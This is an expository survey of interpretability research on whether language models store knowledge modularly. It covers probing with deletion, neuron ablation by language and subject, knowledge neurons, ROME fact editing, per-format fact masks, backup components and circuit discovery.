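Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by deleting that information and checking whether the network's behavior changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer.

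The original probe sorted words into 12 broad classes with 92% accuracy, and removing the word-class information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Probes could also detect the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but removing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, removing the information about phrase beginnings and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively.

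Elazar and colleagues also ran a check that bears more directly on modularity. They gave the word classes back to the damaged model as extra inputs and retrained its final stage. Accuracy rose to 97%, which suggests that the deleted directions held little else that BERT's accuracy depended on, although retraining may have compensated for other losses. When they removed grammatical relations instead and restored them in the same way, accuracy rose only to 74%. But that removal had deleted 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much harm.

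*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later repeated the comparison and found that random deletions did more harm than the original deletion method in two of three cases. Two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE, did not have this problem.

Many researchers use a simpler test and delete only the direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose a layer stores the same yes-or-no answer in two units and the probe uses the first. Deleting that unit disables the probe, but a new probe can get the answer from the second unit, and so can the rest of the network.

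Jiang trained small networks on two tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, such as whether a string has so far contained an odd number of 1s. Deleting one direction found by a probe lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting such directions repeatedly removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4%. The networks therefore depended on what the probes had found. But the repeated deletion typically removed well over half of a layer's 128 directions, so it didn't isolate a compact part of the network.

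Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where a network depends on information. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, to track the nesting of brackets. Probes were most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could recover a concept's broader category in all four models tested, but changing the corresponding directions in one of them, Qwen3 14B, only weakly affected its predictions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, likewise found that the features most closely aligned with a probe for truthfulness need not be the ones that drive a model's answers.

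### Subjects and languages in the same models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, compared probing with a direct search for modules in three language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They divided knowledge by academic subject (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and, separately, by language (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code).

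Armstrong and colleagues recorded the average size of each MLP neuron's activation, ignoring its sign, on text from each of four domains. A neuron's share for a domain is its average there divided by the sum of its four averages. If a neuron averages 7 on Chinese and 1 on each of the others, its share for Chinese is 7/10, or 70%. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for every domain. They counted a neuron as strongly selective if its largest share exceeded 60%.

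For the subjects, a linear probe identified the domain with more than 85% accuracy, but none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed the threshold. For the languages, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons passed it. In a pilot that used full multiple-choice questions for the subjects, the activations at the end of the prompt grouped by the letter the model was about to choose and not by subject, so the experimenters used the question text alone.

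They then tested whether the models depended on these neurons. For each domain, they zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares, measured the damage to all four domains, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing a random 2%. This gives a four-by-four matrix, with a row for each set of zeroed neurons and a column for each domain tested. In a perfectly modular model, all the damage would lie on the diagonal, where the domain tested is the one whose neurons were zeroed.

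For languages, they measured damage in nats, the units of a model's prediction loss. When loss rises by 1 nat, the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) typically falls to about 37% of its former value. Deleting a language's neurons raised the loss on that language by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, so the probability fell to about a sixth of its former value in the first and a twenty-ninth in the last. The loss on other languages changed by an average of between −0.06 and 0.01 nats. Gains and losses could partly cancel in that average, but deleting Mistral's Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and only 0.013 on English.

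The code neurons turned out to matter for something other than code, although these neurons all look like good candidates for unit-level modules. The table shows the percentage of 150 school mathematics problems, worded in English, that each model solved.

| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
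| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Deleting the code neurons lowered scores by 17, 24 and 16 points more than random deletion did. The damage matrix looked clean partly because it had no column for mathematics. If mathematics counts as a separate domain, the code neurons are not a module for code alone. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found neurons in late MLP layers that models need for arithmetic whether the problem appears as symbols, code or words, which supports the connection between code and mathematics.

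Sampling error alone could move each score by several points, so the smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Qwen's score rose after random deletion. But Llama also lost 13 points without its English neurons and 10 without its Chinese ones, so its languages are not as cleanly separated from mathematics as the damage matrix might suggest.

### Do modules form only where the tokens differ?

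Armstrong and colleagues conclude that modules form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Their experiment doesn't establish this, but the hypothesis is reasonable. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so training on Chinese would mostly adjust weights that English doesn't need. Biology and physics questions use much the same English words, so training on them would adjust the same weights.

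The subjects were partly separable. Deleting a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12 to 18 points more than random deletion, and on other subjects by 3 to 8 points. The ratio between the two reached 2.4 in one model. Some of the damage came from deleting the elementary science neurons, which harmed every subject. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues' description of these matrices as "flat" seems too strong.

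The ratio of 2.4 is also hard to compare with the ratios for languages, which ran into the hundreds. The subject tests measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which can't fall much below chance, while the language tests measured prediction loss, which has no upper limit. A ratio also becomes very large when the average damage to other domains is close to zero.

The 60% threshold may also be easier for language neurons to reach than for subject neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 10 on biology terms and 1 on all other words. If a tenth of the words in biomedical questions are biology terms, its average there is 1.9, and its share is 1.9/4.9, or 39%. A neuron that responds ten times as strongly to Chinese as to other languages would average about 10 on Chinese text, because nearly every token is Chinese, and its share would be 10/13, or 77%. The absence of subject neurons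 above 60% could therefore be partly due to the amount of ordinary English in the questions.

The small overlap between the sets of language neurons is weak evidence too. They shared less than 0.3% of their neurons, but the sets for subjects also shared less than 1.7%. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that tokens matter. When text from languages such as Hindi and Chinese was rewritten in the Latin alphabet, the neurons associated with it were mostly different from those for the original script, and barely overlapped with those for English. Shuffling the words changed the neurons much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap was often above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Programming languages, which share many symbols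 and keywords, seem to be an intermediate case. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found small sets of neurons specialised for single languages, but deleting them often harmed related languages as well.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, where a model finalizes its next-token prediction. This makes it less clear what a "Chinese module" contains. Deleting neurons that help produce Chinese characters would greatly increase the loss on Chinese text even if the model could still understand Chinese. A test that asked questions in Chinese and accepted answers in English could help show whether the model had lost the ability to understand Chinese or only the ability to write it.

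The account of training is also an inference, because Armstrong and colleagues did not train models on data separated in different ways. They attribute the effect of Llama's Chinese neurons on mathematics to Chinese mathematical text that the model had presumably seen. A direct test would train two models on the same documents but, for one model, give the biology documents their own set of tokens. If the hypothesis is right, only that model should develop strongly selective biology neurons.

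Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the most important evidence against the "only where" claim in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Apart from some symbols and code, the tasks were in English. Each problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the versions by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to the right answer, rather than how active it is.

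They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a different task, replaced their activations with those from the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they weren't. Some of this difference may reflect format, since seven of the nine physical tasks had the same template. But the separation between kinds of reasoning did not appear in GPT-2, an older and weaker model that can represent the topics but can't solve the reasoning tasks.

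The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Physical and social reasoning are the best test of the token hypothesis, because both use ordinary English prose. For these two, the damage within the domain was about four times the damage outside it, compared with 44 times for the language tasks. A ratio of four is closer to the 2.4 for academic subjects than to the hundreds for Chinese and English. Different tokens may therefore make separation much sharper without being necessary for it. The studies also differ in model size and in how they divide knowledge, so we would need to apply Han and colleagues' method to academic subjects to tell which difference matters.

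Results depend on how researchers choose neurons. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, selected the units that were most active during mathematical or social reasoning in 16 models. Deleting them did no more harm than deleting random units. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, found that deleting neurons chosen by how often they activated on Vietnamese did not reduce LLaMA2-7B's Vietnamese accuracy. Deleting neurons chosen by their estimated contribution to the output lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 37% to 22%, but it also lowered English accuracy from 46% to 35%. For Chinese, deleting neurons chosen this second way did less harm than deleting random ones. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, located language-selective neurons in 17 models, but the asymmetry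 between languages reversed when they ranked the neurons differently.

All these searches assign whole neurons to domains, so they could all miss a subject that has its own direction spread across thousands of neurons.

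## What ablating and editing facts shows about where they are stored

A single fact is a much smaller thing to look for than a language or an academic subject. Philosophers were debating whether a network could store facts separately long before large language models existed. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) starts from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. We think that someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else, and that it makes sense to ask which belief led to a conclusion. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Either belief, or both together, might lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume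 that one of these three explanations is true.

Ramsey and colleagues called this picture propositional modularity, and argued that some neural networks don't fit it.

### Sixteen propositions in four hidden units

Network A, a small network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, learned to judge 16 propositions. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also judged some new propositions correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". Network B learned the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs".

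Ramsey and colleagues found no part of Network A that represented any one proposition. Every judgement used many weights and hidden units, and every weight helped with many judgements. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition helped cause an answer. Network B, which had learned one more proposition, differed from Network A in many of its weights, and they saw no distinct part that held the extra proposition.

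The comparison between the two networks is weak evidence because, if they began training with different random weights, they would probably have ended with different weights even without "Fish have eggs". Counting gives a better argument. Four hidden units can be split into at most four disjoint sets, and their activations have at most four independent directions, so 16 propositions can't each have their own set or direction. But the network also has 68 weights and 5 biases, and counting doesn't rule out 16 separate parts among those. Counting rules out even less in a language model, which has vastly more neurons.

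Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that their network might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. A computer, for example, can scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, and someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but thought their critics had to show that one was likely. Researchers have since spent years looking for hidden encodings of this kind in language models, often because they want to correct or delete individual facts.

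### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT's MLPs, which have 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, for neurons that help the model recall a particular fact. They gave the model prompts with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron's contribution to the right answer. They raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and measured at each step how sensitive the probability of "Dublin" was to that activation. The score is the average sensitivity multiplied by the normal activation. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most phrasings of the same fact, because a neuron that matters for only one phrasing may be responding to the wording rather than the fact.

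The researchers identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while two facts of different types shared only 0.09. The average per fact doesn't establish that BERT needs only about four neurons for a fact, because the researchers adjusted the cut-off for selecting neurons for each type of fact until the average fell between two and five.

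Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The neurons therefore contribute to the answer, but most of its probability remains without them. If a model gave "Dublin" a probability of 50%, for example, a 29% reduction would leave it at about 35%.

Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by changing the knowledge neurons' output weights. They subtracted the numbers that represent the old answer and added eight times those that represent the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. They also selectively damaged whole types of fact, which they measured using perplexity, or how badly the model predicts the answers. Deleting the output of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for places of birth roughly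 doubled perplexity on those facts and raised it by 1% on other types. For places of work, perplexity rose by 141% on those facts and 10% on other types.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. Then they ran it again after adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", which tended to make the model lose the answer, "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the saved activations at one place, to see how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

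Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

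To test this, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the pattern of activations that the subject's name typically produces just before that matrix. The value v is an output that would make the model give the new answer, and an optimiser searches for it. ROME then replaces W with

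W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text and helps limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v.

For example, let C be the identity matrix and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The key (1, 0) retrieves (2, 0), and we want it to retrieve (5, 0). The formula changes only the first row of W, to (5, 1). The key (0, 1) still retrieves (1, 3), but the key (1, 1), which used to retrieve (3, 3), now retrieves (6, 3). When C is the identity, the edit leaves another fact unchanged only if that fact's key is orthogonal to the edited key.

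On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If they are right, a successful edit shows that the edited layer can store a fact, but not that it stored the old one.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised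 this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME left little variation to explain, since its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest for an artificial goal that imitated tracing, which was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

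A plausible explanation is that an edit can override a fact without removing it. Suppose three layers each add 3 to a model's score for "Seattle", and an edit makes a fourth layer add 20 to the score for "Rome". The model will now answer "Rome", although the first three layers still add a total of 9 to the score for "Seattle". We learn that the fourth layer can control the answer, but not where the original fact is stored.

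Tracing has a different limitation, which is that it shows where information is at a given point in the computation, and the weights that supply it may be elsewhere. The activations at layer 15 include everything earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so restoring them can bring back an answer that an earlier layer supplied.

### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". They found the plural neuron for every combination of a plural word and a noun that they tested.

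Suppressing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to use plural words in general. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but usually goes with a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect both the grammatical rule and which words tend to occur together. Suppressing the neurons had a small effect on the model's choices. In the test with the largest effect, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

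ROME changed the model's answers far more reliably, but the changes didn't carry over to other wordings of the same fact, as a change of belief would. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still identified Ottawa as Canada's capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

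Whether such patterns count as knowledge is partly a question about words. The failures are more interesting as an instance of Davies's revision test, in which changing a common cause should update every answer that depends on it. The model may store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", or it may have a common store that ROME overrides for only one kind of prompt. Hase and colleagues' results make the second explanation hard to dismiss, so a failed revision doesn't prove that the model has several copies of the fact.

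### One fact in several question formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked more directly for separate copies of the same fact. They asked models about each fact in different formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model looks up a fact, such as the capital of France, in the same place whatever the format, then learning it in one format should make it available in the others.

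They tested this prediction on 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training. They used 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, each in six formats. A fact counted as known in a format once the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once it knew at least 25% of the facts in it. The prediction was that as soon as the model knew a fact in another format and was competent in the target format, it would know the fact in the target format too.

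This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it, and in 50.3% of cases for a larger model with 32 billion weights. Changing the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference for the smaller model, but at 0.8 the larger model's failure rate fell to 33.5%. Success also depended on the direction of transfer. Leaving aside transfer to true-or-false statements, facts the model knew in a recognition format, such as multiple choice, appeared on time in another format in 3% to 42% of cases, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it could already produce unaided.

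A single store could explain some of these failures if the model knew some facts better than others. Suppose it stores one fact with strength 1 and another with strength 3, and that multiple choice requires strength 1 while open questions require strength 3. The model would get both facts right in multiple choice but only the stronger one in open questions, which would count as a failed prediction. Elhelo and colleagues accept that recognition formats probably require less knowledge. Difficulty explains a failure less naturally when the model could already produce the fact unaided, although generation formats may differ in difficulty too.

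They also tested whether the logarithm of the right answer's probability is the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format, apart from noise. It isn't, and the departure from this pattern accounted for 23% of the variation in the final model. But the example with strengths 1 and 3 could also break the pattern, so the test rejects only a particularly simple kind of common store.

### A mask for each fact and format

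Elhelo and colleagues then searched four models of 7 to 27 billion weights for the components behind these differences. For each combination of a fact and a format, they trained a mask that selects which MLP neurons and attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) to switch off. The training rewarded masks for four properties.

A mask should be necessary, meaning that switching off its components leaves the model no better than guessing. It should be sufficient, meaning that its components' activations can restore the right answer. The researchers tested this by replacing the subject's name with meaningless characters such as "xx" and then patching in those activations from the original question. A mask should also be specific, meaning that neither switching off its components nor patching them affects the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. Finally,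 it should contain as few components as possible. In the main experiment, the researchers did not let two masks for the same fact share a component.

In the main example, which tested countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the components in a mask reduced accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Patching the same components into the garbled question recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy on the target but little elsewhere. In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on the targets fell by 10% to 93%, and accuracy elsewhere changed by at most 2%.

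Elhelo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a common store with a separate access route for each format. Deleting the store should have damaged the fact in every format, and deleting an access route should have damaged every fact in that format, but neither happened.

### Double dissociation and its limits

The masks show the pattern that neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which, for example, damage to one part of a brain impairs reading but not arithmetic, and damage to another part impairs arithmetic but not reading. The first result alone could mean that reading is harder and so more sensitive to any damage. The two results together rule out that explanation, because reading can't be both harder and easier than arithmetic. Many theorists have taken this pattern as evidence of two separate systems.

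The psychologist David Plaut showed in 1995 that a double dissociation doesn't reliably indicate separate components. He studied a neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separate components for concrete and abstract words. Damaging the network in different ways could still produce a double dissociation between the two kinds of word. This can happen because different parts of an overlapping system can matter to different degrees for two tasks.

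The same could happen with question formats. Suppose two neurons, a and b, both have an activation of 1 and together carry one fact. The score for an open question is 3a + b, and the score for a multiple-choice question is a + 3b. The model answers correctly if the score is above 2.

| Neuron removed | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (right) | 4 (right) |
| a | 1 (wrong) | 3 (right) |
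| b | 3 (right) | 1 (wrong) |

Neuron a is necessary for answering the open question, and it is also sufficient, since a alone gives a score of 3. It also seems specific, because removing it leaves the multiple-choice answer right. The same is true of b with the formats reversed. Yet both neurons contribute to both answers. Removing a lowers the multiple-choice score from 4 to 3, but this overlap does not show up in the accuracy. The argument against a common store would also not apply to this system, because it assumes that a mask deletes the whole store, and here each mask deletes half of it.

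Davies has pointed out that the absence of a double dissociation is also inconclusive. Two separate systems may always be damaged together, like the memory cells on one nutrient line. It helps that researchers can choose exactly what to damage in an artificial network, but they may still not have tried the combination of components that would reveal the separation.

### Did the search find modules or carve them out?

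A model has an enormous number of possible masks, and the search was designed to find specific ones, so it might have assembled a set of components that the model doesn't use as a unit.

Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five phrasings of a question and tested it on two others. They also tested its effects on facts they hadn't used in training. These checks make it unlikely that the masks work only for the wording of the training questions. But they tested only formats that they had already trained the masks either to break or to spare, so neuron a in the example would pass however many new phrasings they used.

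In a second check, they retrained the masks without the rule against using the same component twice, and the masks still overlapped very little. For two formats of the same fact, about 5% of the neurons in either mask were in both, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. The rule therefore did not cause the low overlap. However, the penalty for harming other formats seems to have remained, and it would have had a similar effect. If a neuron matters to a fact in two formats, including it in the mask for one would harm the other, so the search would leave it out wherever it found an alternative.

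A harder test would use a format that the search had never tried to spare, and another of their experiments comes close. They let the models write out their reasoning before answering, and reused the masks trained on direct answers. On a set of questions about landmarks, switching off a format's own mask in Gemma-2-9B reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers but by only 12% to 30% with reasoning. Switching off the most damaging mask from another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11% to 31% with reasoning.

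Elhelo and colleagues infer that written reasoning draws on the components for several formats, which is plausible. But the search fitted the masks to direct answers, so in any new setting they might do less of the intended damage and more of the unintended damage. If that explains the result, the masks are less specific than the main results suggest.

A control like Hewitt and Liang's random tags would help to settle this. Researchers could divide several phrasings of one open question into two arbitrary groups and search for a separate mask for each. If the search found clean masks for these groups too, its success with real formats would mean much less. Some evidence suggests that the search can't cleanly separate every format. On a scale where 0 is a perfectly clean ablation, recognition formats averaged 0.21 and generation formats 0.11, so recognition formats were harder to separate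 on average.

Using the masks, researchers can often disable a fact in one format while largely sparing it in the others. Any part they can remove this way is a module in the sense used so far, however they found it. The masks are much weaker evidence that the model has a separate cause for each format, as Davies's criterion would require. They also partly answer Ramsey and colleagues. It makes sense to ask whether a given set of components caused an answer, because researchers can switch them off and see whether the answer changes. But the everyday belief that Paris is the capital of France should be one state that causes many different answers, and these experiments haven't found such a state.

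### Choosing components without ablation

Researchers can avoid some of the worry about carving by choosing components with one kind of evidence and testing them with another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) did this in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* with two mixture-of-experts models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer instead of one large MLP. These two have 128 experts in nearly every layer and route each token to eight of them.

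Bandarkar and colleagues asked each question in 12 to 42 languages and kept those that a model answered correctly in only some of them. They then looked for experts that the model used more when it was right than when it was wrong. They excluded experts that the model used heavily on many questions, as well as those in the first and last layers, which mostly handle the language itself. This left an average of 20 experts per question in GLM and 17 in Qwen, out of about 6,000 in each model.

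Bandarkar and colleagues found that switching off a question's experts turned 48.0% of GLM's right answers and 35.5% of Qwen's into wrong ones. Switching off a different question's experts did so in only about 7% of cases. With a question's own experts off, GLM could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions correctly in any language. The researchers did not use ablation to choose the experts, so this is good evidence that the experts matter to the particular question.

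This result isn't evidence that each fact has its own experts, because two questions chosen at random will rarely depend on the same experts even if every expert serves thousands of facts. GLM has 106 billion weights, about 95% of them in its experts, so 20 experts contain roughly 350 million weights and must do much more than support one fact. The method also applies only to facts that a model recalls unreliably. Ablation was less effective when the model had been right in more than 80% of languages, perhaps because the model can retrieve well-known facts in more ways.

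### When other components make up for the loss

If a model has several routes to an answer, ablating one of them can have little effect. Suppose component B supplies an answer only when component A fails to. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would make the model fail.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in a 7-billion-weight language model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's direct effect, meaning how strongly its own output pushes towards the model's chosen answer. They also measured how much that answer's score fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes that push and may also disrupt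 later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more towards the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Some of the later MLPs normally reduce the leading answer's score, and they reduced it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence from individual examples largely anecdotal, and the compensation was only partial. It is still surprising because they had trained the model without dropout, which switches off components at random during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

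A model can also offset part of the effect of an ablation without any other component changing what it does. Chinchilla divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size before it computes the scores for possible answers, so removing one contribution can make the others count for more. In a simplified version, suppose the activations are 6 in the direction of the answer, including 2 from one attention head, and 8 in another direction. Their length is 10, so the answer's score is 6/10 = 0.6. Without the head, the activations are 4 and 8, their length is about 8.94, and the score is about 0.45. If the model had still divided by 10, the score would have fallen to 0.4, so the rescaling recovers nearly a quarter of the drop.

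Backup copies can make a modular fact look distributed. If a model has two complete copies of a fact, deleting only one may have no effect, and a researcher might infer that the fact is spread throughout the network. But deleting both could remove that fact and nothing else. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that something similar limited their results. Switching off experts sometimes corrected a wrong answer, and did so more often than chance variation between runs would explain, which suggests that the models can reach an answer in more than one way.

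Backups can also create the opposite illusion, making a component with several roles seem to have only one. Suppose a component helps a model recall a fact in both open questions and multiple choice, but only multiple choice has a backup. Ablating the component would damage only the model's answers to open questions, so the component would look dedicated to open questions. A researcher can check for this by holding the later components at their original activations during the ablation, which stops them from compensating. But this also blocks any real effect the component has through the later components.

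## How many circuits explain the same behaviour

The masks that Elhelo and colleagues found were lists of components. A circuit also specifies the connections between components, so it should give a fuller account of how a network gets from a question to an answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subgraphs of one model that both perform indirect object identification perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%. In this task, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The result is a counterexample to what the paper calls the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that a behaviour has only one circuit. Researchers often imply this when they write about "the circuit" for a behaviour.

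This matters for modularity because a circuit is a natural candidate for the part of the network dedicated to a skill. If two almost entirely different circuits pass the same tests, at most one can be that part, and perhaps neither is.

### From a task to a circuit

A circuit search starts with a task that has clear right answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models read sequences of unrelated words that ended by repeating their opening, such as A B C D … A B C, where the correct next word is D. Each sequence also had a corrupted version, in which random words replaced the repeated opening so that the model had nothing to copy.

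The researchers then have to decide what counts as a part. Bayat Makou and colleagues treated each attention head and each MLP as a node, and drew an edge wherever one component can read what another has written to the residual stream. Their largest model has 80,581 edges.

The ACDC algorithm prunes this graph one edge at a time. It replaces the activations passing along an edge with those from the corrupted run, then compares the model's next-word probabilities with the original ones. The difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the difference is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. In the largest model, it kept an average of 2.8% of the edges. Faster methods, such as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), estimate the effect of every edge at once, using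 a calculation like the one Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.

Researchers judge the resulting circuit by four measures. Faithfulness is how closely the output matches the full model's when only the circuit's edges carry normal activations and all the others carry corrupted ones. Sufficiency is the model's accuracy under the same conditions. To measure necessity, researchers corrupt only the circuit's edges, which should make accuracy fall sharply. Minimality is the fraction of the model's edges that are in the circuit, and smaller is better.

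The scores depend on how strictly researchers apply these tests. Many studies preserve all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried this more lenient test on the edges shared by their circuits for the largest model. Accuracy was 85 percentage points higher than when they preserved only the edges ACDC had selected.

ACDC's result can also depend on the order in which it tests the edges. Suppose edges a and b both carry the answer and either is enough. If ACDC tests a first, the output doesn't change, so it removes a. It then has to keep b, because nothing else carries the answer. If it had tested b first, it would have kept a. A slight change in the examples could have a similar effect when two edges are almost equally important.

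### 85 circuits for one logic gate

ACDC returns a single circuit, so it can't show how many others would have passed the same tests. In a tiny network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did this in 2025 with small networks trained on logic functions. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this study the most systematic demonstration that several circuits can explain the same behaviour.

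Researchers tried two ways to explain a network's behaviour. The first was to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. In one small network trained on exclusive-or, 85 different circuits gave the right answer for every input. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 possible interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

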